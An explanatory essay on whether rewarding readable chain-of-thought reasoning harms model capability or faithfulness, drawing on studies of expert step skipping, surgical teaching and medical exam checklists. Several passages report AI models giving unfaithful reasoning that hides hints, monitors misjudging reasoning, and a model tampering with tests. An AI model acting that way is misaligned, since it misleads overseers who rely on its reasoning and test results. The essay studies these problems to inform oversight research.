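# Training AI models to reason the way evaluators prefer when experts reason differently

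## What it means to reward reasoning for how it reads

Many recent large language models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. Developers can train a model on whether its final answer is right, and also on how its working reads to an evaluator, the person or model whose judgement becomes a reward or a training label. Evaluators often like complete, orderly steps, but skilled people often skip steps, and it isn't obvious that models work best that way either. Training on evaluators' preferences might therefore make a model less capable, or lead it to produce working that reads well but misdescribes how it got the answer. The second risk matters because people also read the chain of thought to check what a model is doing.

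Take a small problem. Two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 21; what is the sum of their squares? An expert might write two lines:

1. 10² − 2 × 21
2. = 58

A teacher might write eight:

1. Call the numbers x and y.
2. Their sum gives x + y = 10.
3. Their product gives xy = 21.
4. Squaring the sum gives (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y².
5. So x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy.
6. Put in the known values: 10² − 2 × 21.
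7. That is 100 − 42.
8. The answer is 58.

Both solutions are correct, and most evaluators would probably reward the teacher's. The expert's first line relies on an unstated identity, so a reader who doesn't know the identity has nothing to check. Some grading rules build in this preference for steps that are easy to check. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled the steps of model-written maths solutions, and a correct step could still count as negative if its computations were hard to verify. An evaluator fluent in algebra might prefer the expert's two lines because there is less to read.

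### Solving, reporting and evaluating

Quite possibly, neither text shows how its writer found the answer. Many people who see a sum of 10 and a product of 21 think of 3 and 7 at once, then add their squares, 9 and 49. A teacher who did that could still write out the algebra, because it also works for numbers that don't factor as easily.

How a solver reaches an answer, what the solver reports, and what an evaluator thinks good reasoning looks like can all differ. The evaluator sees only the report. Rewarding the report changes the report, but it changes the solving only to the extent that the two are linked. The link is loose for people, who often solve a problem one way and write it up another. For a model, the link depends on whether the model needs the text to compute its answer.

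### How training turns a judgement into a habit

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to imitate example texts. A model fine-tuned on thousands of eight-line solutions will write eight-line solutions, whether or not it solves problems best that way.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*). The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and it discourages the model from losing its fluency or exploiting flaws in the reward.

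When the reward is all or nothing, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces now and then. Clay and colleagues tried to teach models one exact film quotation, with a reward only for the full string. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned it after a plateau of 40 steps, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. They also found that a reward with enough accurate partial credit can teach a model behaviour that it almost never showed at the start, so the limit comes from the all-or-nothing reward. Fine-tuning on the quotation beforehand made the learning quick even without partial credit. Presumably, fine-tuning on a few examples would also make it possible to reinforce a style of reasoning that the model would otherwise hardly ever try.

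An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. If the correct answer is 58, a response of 58 gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A process reward grades the individual steps, so a solution that goes wrong on line six can still get credit for the first five. A preference reward depends on how the reasoning reads to an evaluator, apart from whether the answer is right. In practice, process and preference rewards overlap. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) puts rewards for valid steps in the same category as rewards for brevity or for keeping to a style. They still differ in that how well a step in an algebra solution reads depends on the reader, and whether it is valid does not.

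Rewarding only outcomes can also change a model's style. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive an exact rule for any trait that can be scored from the prompt and response alone. Over one training step, the trait's average level changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each response's probability. Traits that correlate with reward therefore spread, even if they aren't part of what is rewarded. In one test, they trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. By the same logic, if a model's terse solutions are right more often than its long ones, an outcome reward will make terse solutions more common.

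### Four properties that come apart

Capability is how often the model solves the task. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning and spot its errors. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour from what they can observe, which here is its chain of thought. A good textbook proof by an honest author has all four, which may be why people treat them as the same thing.

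A model that reaches the right answer through a page of private abbreviations is capable but not legible. Real models show a milder version of this. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial chains of thought from 12 models to much weaker models and counted how often the weaker models could then get the answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39) and Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking third on accuracy and first on helpfulness.

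Reasoning that is legible but poor is easy to find. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4 by whether a human can follow the text, and a muddled chain of thought that heads down a wrong path can still earn a 4. The paper scores coverage separately, by whether the text includes all the needed steps. A complete derivation in a code nobody can read gets full marks for coverage and none for legibility. It is also faithful if the model really computes with that code.

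The teacher who guessed 3 and 7 and then wrote out the algebra gave an explanation that is legible but not faithful. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic found the same thing in models by adding hints to test questions and keeping the cases where the hint affected the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

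Faithfulness and monitorability are the two properties people most often treat as one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a model that looks for security flaws in code. When they suppressed an internal direction associated with the written step of identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is some causal evidence that the step affects the answer, but it falls well short of proving that the whole text is faithful. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury graded the analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, while always answering "correct" would have scored 0.53. It marked as correct one analysis that blamed null characters for a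 memory overflow the code could not produce.

In the other study by Li and colleagues, a monitor could tell which answers a cited authority had changed, although nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful. This is weak evidence for the value of reading the reasoning, because a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. A clearer example of monitorability, in this case without capability, is a model that writes "Let's hack" in its chain of thought, tampers with the tests and still fails the coding task, since the overseer has everything needed to catch it.

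### Working memory or an account for a reader

Nearly all leading models use a network design called the Transformer, which computes each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the chain of thought. On problems that need that many steps, the text serves as working memory, and the model can't reach the answer without it. On an easy problem, the model can work out the answer before it writes anything. The text then explains the answer to a reader, and that explanation may be true or a rationalisation after the fact.

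One can test which role the text plays by making the model answer at once. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, count the chain of thought as necessary if the model would give the same answer directly less than 1% of the time. This rules out rationalisation, though it doesn't make the text complete. On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that had needed a chain of thought, and the text almost never mentioned that influence. The reason is probably that a model can need the text for one part of a task and not for another. It might have to write in order to convert laboratory values into familiar units, for example, while an attribute like age enters the answer in a single pass at the end. (The experiments used open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and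 larger models may behave differently.)

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists scaffolding as a form of unfaithfulness. In this case, the model needs the extra passes that come with writing more tokens, but the words don't reflect what those passes compute. The paper also notes that models need to write out a shrinking share of their work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could do a much larger set of tasks with no chain of thought.

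The comparison with experts is weak here. The expert who writes 10² − 2 × 21 has used the identity so often that it takes no attention, and could write out the missing lines on request. When a line is missing from a model's text, the network may have done the step internally or not at all, and a reader can't tell which from the text. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues worry that penalizing length might lead a model to cut steps that matter.

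Evaluators' preference for full steps can also make a model more accurate. Writing out eight lines of algebra probably adds little to what an expert can do, but it gives a model more passes to compute with. The way experts reason is good evidence that strong reasoning need not look the way evaluators expect, but we can't infer much from it about whether a terse model is skilled.

### A reward with two terms

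Where the style that evaluators like is also the more accurate one, there is no conflict. Suppose it isn't. A model can answer in a compressed style, which is right 80% of the time and has an average approval of 0.3 from evaluators, or step by step, which is right 70% of the time with an approval of 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) The developers set

reward = accuracy + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. The compressed style earns 0.80 + 0.3w on average and the step-by-step style earns 0.70 + 0.9w. They tie when 0.10 = 0.60w, so once w exceeds 1/6, training favours the less accurate style.

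One fix is to count approval only when the answer is correct. If evaluators approve of right and wrong answers at the same rate within each style, the compressed style now earns 0.80 × (1 + 0.3w) and the step-by-step style earns 0.70 × (1 + 0.9w). The two styles now tie at w = 0.10/0.39, or about 0.26. This helps, but above that weight the less accurate step-by-step style still earns more, because evaluators approve of its correct solutions more often.

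| w | Compressed, approval always counts | Step by step, approval always counts | Compressed, approval counts only if correct | Step by step, approval counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

When w = 0.2 and approval always counts, a model that switches entirely from compressed to step-by-step answers raises its reward from 0.86 to 0.88, but its accuracy falls by ten points. Developers who watched only the reward would think the model had improved. The penalty for drifting from the starting model might stop the switch partway.

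Those ten points are a legibility tax, the capability lost when a model is trained to be legible as well as correct. Experiments with prover-verifier games, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can check, have measured this tax in real models. Summed rewards of this sort have also been used in practice. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) added a reward term for keeping the chain of thought in one language, and accepted slightly worse performance for better readability.

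The jury in the security study had the reference answer and still marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, so assuming that evaluators approve equally of right and wrong answers may not be as pessimistic as it sounds. Even an evaluator who never approved of a wrong solution would only reproduce the repaired reward, which has a threshold of 0.26.

The assumption that each style has a fixed accuracy is more doubtful. A model that practises writing full steps may get better at it, and one that can choose its style for each problem may lose much less than ten points. A smaller accuracy gap also lowers the weight needed to make the model switch, because in the simple version that threshold is the accuracy gap divided by the approval gap. If full steps reduce accuracy by only two points, a weight just above 0.03 is enough.

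## Geometry experts who skip steps

The expert who writes 10² − 2 × 21 could fill in the missing algebra on request, but geometry experts can't always supply their skipped steps straight away. For *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving* (1989), the Carnegie Mellon psychologists Koedinger and Anderson asked skilled people to talk aloud while they planned proofs. The plans left out more than half of the steps in the finished proofs. Koedinger and Anderson argue that the experts planned without those steps, rather than doing them too quickly to mention.

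### A seven-step proof planned in two steps

The five participants were two graduate students in mathematics, two psychology researchers with long experience of geometry, and a high school geometry teacher. Four solved one problem each and the fifth solved eight, which gave 12 recordings.

In one problem, a line runs from corner B of triangle ABC to a point D on the opposite side, AC. Angle ADB is a right angle, and BD cuts angle ABC in half. The task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. A full written proof takes seven steps:

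1. Angle ADB is a right angle, so AC and BD are perpendicular.
2. So angles ADB and CDB are equal.
3. BD bisects angle ABC, so angles ABD and CBD are equal.
4. Triangles ABD and CBD share the side BD.
5. Two angles and the side between them match, so the triangles are congruent (the same shape and size).
6. So the sides AD and DC are equal.
7. So D is the midpoint of AC.

One expert had a plan after 13 seconds. The expert read the first given fact, said "perpendicular on both sides", read the second given fact, and announced that the proof was done. Koedinger and Anderson count two inferences in this plan, the perpendicular lines (step 1) and the congruent triangles (step 5). The expert named the second only afterwards, while explaining that the triangles were congruent and that "we can determine anything from there". The expert didn't look at what the problem had asked for until after this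 explanation.

In the other recordings, the experts also skipped steps while planning and filled them in when they wrote down or explained the solution.

### Fusion or recognition

The standard explanation at the time was that practice merges steps. A beginner applies each geometry rule separately. When one rule repeatedly follows another, the mind combines them into a single rule that goes straight from the first condition to the last result. Anderson's own theory of skill, ACT*, included this process, called composition, and Soar, a rival computer model of the mind, had a similar one.

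In the midpoint problem, a beginner would go through all seven steps. After enough practice, steps 1 and 2 might fuse into a rule that leads directly from a right angle to the equality of the two neighbouring angles. That rule might then fuse with the next few steps, until the expert could go from the two given facts to congruent triangles in one step. But steps 5 and 6 could just as well fuse, and then the expert would skip the congruent triangles and mention the equal sides.

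Koedinger and Anderson propose that experts recognise familiar figures in the diagram. They built a computer simulation, the Diagram Configuration model, which stores its knowledge as schemas. Each schema holds a figure, usually a statement about the figure as a whole, some statements about its parts, and a list of ways to prove the schema. In the schema for two triangles with a shared side, the whole statement is that the triangles are congruent, and there are five part statements, two about equal sides and three about equal angles. Any of six pairs of these part statements is enough to prove the schema, and once it is proved, all its statements become available at once.

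To solve the midpoint problem, the model first finds the figures in the diagram, including a line meeting another at right angles and two triangles that share BD. The given right angle proves the perpendicular schema, which also includes the fact that angles ADB and CDB are equal. The model takes "BD bisects angle ABC" to mean that angles ABD and CBD are equal. These two pairs of equal angles are one of the six combinations that prove the triangle schema, so the model also derives that AD = DC, AB = BC and the angles at A and C are equal. Every statement about the diagram is now known, so any goal the problem might set can be proved. That would explain how the expert could stop before reading the goal.

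None of the five missing steps was a separate inference in this plan. The schemas included the equal angles at D and the equal sides AD and DC, and the shared side was part of the figure. The other two steps only state what "bisects" and "midpoint" mean.

Planning this way also makes the search much smaller. For one of the harder problems, the shortest written proof had seven steps, and Koedinger and Anderson estimated that a systematic search for it would visit more than a million states. The shortest solution with schemas had three steps, and the search for it visited at most eight states.

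The idea comes from chess, where William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that strong players see a board as a small number of familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, each of which can prompt a move. Gobet and Wood (1999), in *Expertise, models of learning and computer-based tutoring*, put the number of chunks an expert knows at around 10,000. Researchers later revised Chase and Simon's theory because experts stored new information in long-term memory faster than it allowed. They added larger patterns to the theory, called templates, with slots that an expert can quickly fill with details such as which piece stands on a certain square.

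### Why fusion fits badly

The Diagram Configuration model predicts that experts will mention the whole statements of schemas and skip most other steps. Its predictions for the midpoint problem were all correct. Across all 12 recordings, the finished proofs had 97 steps, and the model predicted 80 of them correctly (29 mentioned and 51 skipped). Guessing "skipped" every time would have been right for at most 65. Fusion alone doesn't predict this pattern, because it gives little indication of which neighbouring steps will merge.

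Koedinger and Anderson report that a match this good would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. I would discount that figure somewhat if this test were the only evidence, because it treats the 97 steps as independent even though one person supplied eight of the recordings.

 The model also grew out of verbal reports like these, so the match isn't a test on fresh data.

Their other evidence is that, after planning, the experts couldn't always fill in the skipped steps immediately. If they had made their shortcuts by combining textbook rules, they should still have been able to recall those rules easily, since every written proof needs them. This is probably the most direct sign that the experts hadn't done the steps, although the paper gives no count of how often it happened.

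Fusion would also produce too many rules. The triangle schema is equivalent to six rules with five conclusions each. Building such rules by merging smaller ones would also produce versions with two, three or four conclusions, and shortcuts that the schemas don't contain, such as one from congruent triangles straight to perpendicular lines. A hierarchy could steer fusion toward the right steps, but then someone would have to explain how people learn it.

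Koedinger and Anderson admitted a similar gap in their work, since they couldn't yet say how people learn the figures. Lane, Gobet and Cheng (2000) later took up that problem in *Predicting Perceptual Chunks with a Computational Model of Problem Solving with Diagrams*, which describes a program that learns perceptual chunks and uses them to solve problems with diagrams.

The recordings alone can't show whether experts skip steps through recognition or simple fusion, because people may do things they don't mention, and talking aloud can affect how they perform. The evidence for recognition is the pattern of skipped steps and the trouble experts had restoring them. This is good evidence against simple fusion in geometry, where there is a diagram to recognise, but weaker evidence about algebra.

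### Skipping on paper and skipping in the head

Stephen Blessing and John Anderson studied step skipping in something closer to algebra in *How People Learn to Skip Steps* (1996). Their task, Symbol Fun, replaces letters and operators with unfamiliar symbols, and the solver has to get one symbol alone on the left. Blessing and Dronek (2006), in *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*, give this example from a similar version:

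| Symbol Fun | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|
| ♥℘Γ↔Φ | −x + A = B |
| ♥℘↔Φ♥Γ | −x = B − A |
| ℘↔ΦΓ | x = B + A |

The last line would be wrong in ordinary algebra, where x = A − B, but Symbol Fun has its own rules. *The Use of Prior Knowledge in Learning from Examples* (Blessing, 1996) explains that an artificial task lets experimenters control what people know at the start. Knowing algebra still helped those who saw its connection to Symbol Fun.

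Blessing and Anderson used what people said as they worked to distinguish two kinds of skipping. In overt skipping, the solver works out a step mentally without writing it down, while in covert skipping the solver doesn't work it out at all. With practice, someone may move from overt to covert skipping.

Blessing and Dronek tried to tell these apart without relying on what people say. They had 26 undergraduates solve 96 Symbol Fun problems. Half had to leave out the middle line from the start, and the other half only after 48 problems. At four points, everyone judged whether one line followed from another, with the middle line missing in half of the 54 pairs. Someone who still does both steps mentally should be slower when a line is missing.

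The students who had written every line for the first 48 problems never seemed to stop doing the middle step. Their disadvantage on pairs with a missing line grew over the experiment and was barely statistically significant by the end (F(1,24) = 4.38, p < .05). Blessing and Dronek suggest that once people are practised at the separate steps, merging them may not be worth the effort. The study is small, but it shows why a missing line is poor evidence that someone skipped the step in their head, since these students left the line out because the experimenters told them to.

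A solution can also be short without skipping steps. *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems* (Ngu and Phan, 2022) describes interviews in which algebra experts discussed equations such as 7(n + 13) = 42. One expert preferred to divide by 7 first, which gives n + 13 = 6 and then n = −7. Multiplying out the bracket first takes one more line. The expert's solution shows every step and is shorter because the method is better.

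So a request to show the missing steps can get different things. An overt skipper can report a step that really took place. A covert skipper has to work it out now. Koedinger and Anderson describe the write-up of a geometry plan as a series of small new problems, each one to three steps long, which the expert solves by memory or search. The result is a reconstruction. It can be a perfectly good proof, and it lets other people check the plan, but it doesn't describe the planning. An evaluator who rewards complete proofs is rewarding experts for doing this second job well. (Surgeons and doctors also leave steps out when they describe their work.)

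### Shortcuts that misfire

Koedinger and Anderson found that when geometry experts skipped steps, the inferences in their plans never led to a statement that couldn't be proved. They use this to reject another theory, in which experts simplify a rule by dropping one of its conditions, since rules like that would sometimes lead to statements that can't be proved.

Skipping steps is safe only if the solver checks that a schema applies. The Diagram Configuration model recognizes figures partly from estimated slopes and lengths, so it can pick out triangles that merely look congruent. This does no harm, because the model must still prove the schema before using it. A person who skipped that check would accept the triangles as congruent based on their appearance.

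Habit can also make people miss a simple solution, as the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942. In his best-known task, people measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems of this type, people tend to use the same method without looking for another. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, that method gives 42. Many people with the habit don't see that they can fill the 28-unit jar and pour off 3.

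Arithmetic habits can also interfere with algebra. Undergraduates who had just practised addition facts were less likely to solve equations such as 6 + 8 + 4 = 7 + __ under time pressure. The answer is 11, but someone who adds up the numbers without considering the equals sign might write 18 or 25.

Blessing and Dronek use Luchins's finding to explain why people keep doing every step, so habit doesn't always favour shortcuts. An evaluator who insists on every step may catch a misapplied shortcut, but may also keep people from developing a good one.

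### Training language models to skip steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended this research to AI models. They trained two small models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), on a version of the Symbol Fun task, on adding long numbers, and on working out which way someone faces after a list of turns.

Liu and colleagues first trained a model on complete solutions, each paired with an instruction to solve the problem in the number of steps that solution used. They then asked the model to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps. They kept the short solutions that reached the right answer, mixed them with the complete ones, and trained a new model on the mixture. They did this five times. For the final test, they trained a model on the mixture without telling it how many steps to use.

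When Liu and colleagues first asked Llama 2 to skip one step in the algebra task, it nearly always wrote the requested number of steps. But only 8% of its answers were correct, and only 3% were correct when it skipped two steps. Those few correct answers were enough to start the process. On the other two tasks, the models didn't shorten their solutions on request, so the researchers made some short examples by hand. For addition, they merged two single-digit sums into one two-digit sum, which is much like fusion. For directions, they dropped neighbouring turns that cancel out, such as a right followed by a left, which is closer to recognising a pattern.

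Accuracy on familiar problems stayed at 99% or above. The hardest test problems were much longer than anything in training. In the hardest addition problems, for example, both numbers had four to seven digits, compared with at most three in training.

| Model and task | Average steps on familiar problems, full solutions only | Average steps, mixed solutions | Accuracy on hardest problems, full solutions only | Accuracy, mixed solutions |
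|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, algebra | 3.19 | 2.43 | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 2, addition | 2.86 | 1.46 | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama 2, directions | 7.01 | 6.45 | 42.0% | 51.8% |
| phi-3-mini, algebra | 3.19 | 2.75 | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| phi-3-mini, addition | 2.86 | 2.08 | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| phi-3-mini, directions | 7.01 | 6.12 | 62.7% | 73.9% |

The mixture helped in most cases, but the models still failed most of the hardest algebra and addition problems. Some of the gains may be noise. Each figure is an average of three runs, and for phi-3-mini on directions, the runs with only full solutions had a standard deviation of 18 points, which is larger than the gain. Extra training doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since training longer on full solutions often made the models worse on the hardest problems.

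Liu and colleagues also trained phi-3-mini on the short algebra solutions alone. Its accuracy on moderately harder problems was 93.7%, compared with 98.0% when trained on full solutions alone and 99.0% when trained on the mixture. On the hardest problems, the model was more accurate when trained on short solutions alone than on full ones alone (7.9% against 4.1%), and the mixture again gave the highest accuracy. At least on this task, a developer would have lost some accuracy by keeping only the complete solutions that evaluators tend to like, or only the short ones.

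Liu and colleagues used small models on toy problems and selected solutions by correctness and length, with nobody judging how the solutions read. Their experiment also doesn't show whether the models skipped steps overtly or covertly, because they measured only the text and the answers.

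## Doctors and surgeons: omitted steps and checklist scores

Surgeons can explain an operation to a trainee without ever filling in the steps they skip, whereas geometry experts eventually have to fill in theirs, because a proof with gaps isn't finished. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury to the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one went through a structured interview. The surgeons who described it from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

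An action step is something the surgeon does, such as making an incision. A decision step is a choice and the signs used to make it, such as whether to continue a procedure based on how well the patient is tolerating it.

### How researchers count the missing steps

To say that an expert left something out, researchers need a complete list to compare against. They build it with cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for recovering knowledge that experts don't volunteer. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) did this for an open cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through a membrane at the front of the neck. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the goal, the equipment, the reasons for and against operating, every action, and every decision, including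 when to choose each alternative. They turned each interview into a written procedure and sent it to that surgeon for correction. Then they merged the six versions into one "gold standard" list, which all six surgeons reviewed.

The most detailed account of what surgeons omit concerns colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching the procedure to junior residents. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed each surgeon about the recording and used the interviews to compile two lists, one of 26 essential steps and one of decisions. The table shows how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

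| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The decisions the three surgeons omitted came from a list that included how hard one can push without causing harm and whether the bowel is clean enough to examine. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers.

A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), compared how three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy with a list of steps drawn partly from interviews with other surgeons. On average, the three left out 51% of the 27 action steps and 73% of the decision steps, though the list had only five decisions. They explained how to carry out an action just 13% of the time. When the researchers then asked them to recall the procedure freely, they named 20 of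 the 46 items on the full list, and pointed questions raised this to 31.

### Why surgeons leave steps out

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation. They argue that, with years of practice, surgeons stop attending to the basic elements of a task and lose access to the decisions they make. That seems too strong, since the colonoscopy surgeons supplied many of the missing steps themselves once an interviewer asked the right questions, though some of their answers may have been reconstructions, as with the geometry experts' write-ups. Automation also doesn't explain the cricothyrotomy results well. Campbell and colleagues point out that even expert surgeons rarely perform one, yet the experts omitted about as much there as in colonoscopy. Cutting and placing tubes may be automatic even in a rare operation, but the decisions specific to that operation shouldn't be.

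The way researchers build the list probably also inflates omission rates. If a merged list includes a step that only one surgeon out of six named, a surgeon who works differently will appear to have forgotten it. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted standard existed for colonoscopy and that other experts might have produced a different list. They also had only one analyst. Each teaching study had three surgeons, so the exact percentages mean little. But every surgeon in the colonoscopy study missed more than half of the decisions, and the list would need a lot of unnecessary items to account for that.

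How much experts can report depends a good deal on what researchers ask them for. In *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* (Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, 2015), 20 experienced endoscopists talked through real procedures after researchers briefed them to mention their goals, predictions and the cues they were using. Some described very subtle cues. One knew that the instrument was forming a loop inside the patient because the image on the screen no longer moved in step with it, and another could feel a sort of clunk when a loop came out.

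The missing steps seem to matter to learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to a standard cricothyrotomy lesson or to one built from the gold standard list. Surgeons then watched the trainees operate on a model, without knowing which lesson each had taken. The trainees taught from the list scored 17.75 out of 19 on average, and the others scored 15.14. However, the researchers derived the scoring checklist from the same task analysis as the list-based lesson, and one of the surgeons they had interviewed taught that lesson. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the procedure.

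So complete steps can be good teaching material even when experts don't state them unprompted. But someone who shows more of the steps isn't necessarily the better surgeon or doctor, and examiners who assess doctors have had to address this directly.

### An examination that placed doctors below students

Many medical schools test clinical skill with an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a series of rooms, called stations, and do a task in each, often an interview with someone trained to play a patient. The examiner may tick off items on a checklist, such as whether the candidate asked about sleep, or rate the performance as a whole.

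*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared these two kinds of score in 14 clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each participant interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes. An examiner filled in a checklist of yes-or-no items about content and gave global ratings of how the participant conducted the interview. Participants offered a diagnosis after two minutes and another at the end.

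On the global ratings, the family physicians scored significantly better than the residents and clerks. On the checklists, they scored significantly worse than both.

This might happen because a doctor who suspects depression early on can ask only the few questions that would confirm it or rule it out, and loses a mark for every other question on the list. A clerk with no strong suspicion asks them all and gets the marks. If a medical school selected people on checklist scores alone, it would favour the clerk's way of interviewing, and candidates who knew the scoring would have good reason to practise it. Checklist scoring is probably the closest thing in human assessment to a reward for visible thoroughness.

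Diagnoses became more accurate between the second minute and the fifteenth, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. With 14 people per group and two cases each, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, Hodges and colleagues showed that two ways of judging visible performance gave different results for experienced doctors, but they didn't show that people who diagnosed more accurately got lower checklist scores. A global rating is also an evaluator's preference. The examiner could presumably see who looked like an established doctor, which might have raised the physicians' ratings more than their yes-or-no checklist scores.

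In a follow-up study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) looked for what experienced interviewers do differently. They coded every utterance in two 15-minute interviews by each of 14 clerks, 14 residents and 14 family physicians. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the physicians said. The rest included summaries, empathic comments and information for the patient, none of which scores points on a checklist that only counts questions. But the patterns were subtle, and only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. Whatever the examiners had responded to in their global ratings would be hard to turn into another checklist.

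### How well the result has held up

The 1999 finding became widely accepted in medical education, though it rested on two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh (2019) tested it with internal medicine residents in their first four years of training, using three sittings of a nine-station exam. At just one of the 27 stations, ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists can capture increasing expertise, and that examiners should choose between checklists and ratings based on the exam's purpose.

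This is good evidence against the general claim that checklists can't detect growing skill. But it doesn't test the most surprising result from Hodges and colleagues, the drop in scores between residents and practising physicians, because everyone Wood and Pugh studied was still in training. Thoroughness may rise with skill for the first several years and then fall as doctors learn which questions they can leave out. That would fit both studies, but neither followed the same people for long enough to find out.

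Some evidence suggests that students who show a fuller visible process give better answers. Kiesewetter, Ebersbach and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Problem Solving Patterns of Medical Students Correlate with Success*, recorded 23 medical students thinking aloud over three kidney cases. In 37 of the 66 usable recordings, the student gathered and analysed information, weighed it against hypotheses and settled on a conclusion. This full pattern correlated fairly strongly with a correct diagnosis (φ = 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match). Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers defined the pattern, because they counted settling on a diagnosis or treatment as one element of it, and a student who never reached a diagnosis could not have given a correct one.

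A checklist also doesn't have to reward every step. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) started with lists of about 20 items for six simulated cases, which 155 final-year medical students had taken. Four clinicians picked the items that help to tell one likely diagnosis from another. Scores based on these items alone separated strong from weak students better, with average item discrimination rising from 0.28 to 0.42. The simulated patients, who filled in the checklists, also recorded these items more accurately. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so those items add noise to a score meant to measure clinical reasoning.

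Examiners can get a similar effect by giving important items more marks. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, rescored a final-year examination with and without such weights. The weighted checklist agreed more closely with the examiners' overall grades. The weights changed the outcome for only 3% of candidates, who were near the pass mark. Homer and colleagues also cite Ilgen and colleagues' review of 45 studies, which found the evidence for checklists stronger than many had thought.

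So the problem with the 1999 checklists may have been which items they included. This is only partly reassuring for anyone who rewards individual reasoning steps, because the items have to be chosen by people who already know which steps affect the answer.

### Why people in the middle explain more

The checklist result has a counterpart in research on how doctors remember and explain cases. In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) asked people at different levels of training to study a case and then write down what they remembered. Those at intermediate levels remembered more than the novices or the experts, a pattern psychologists call the intermediate effect. When explaining cases, residents also tend to state more facts and rules than students or senior doctors do, according to *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum*.

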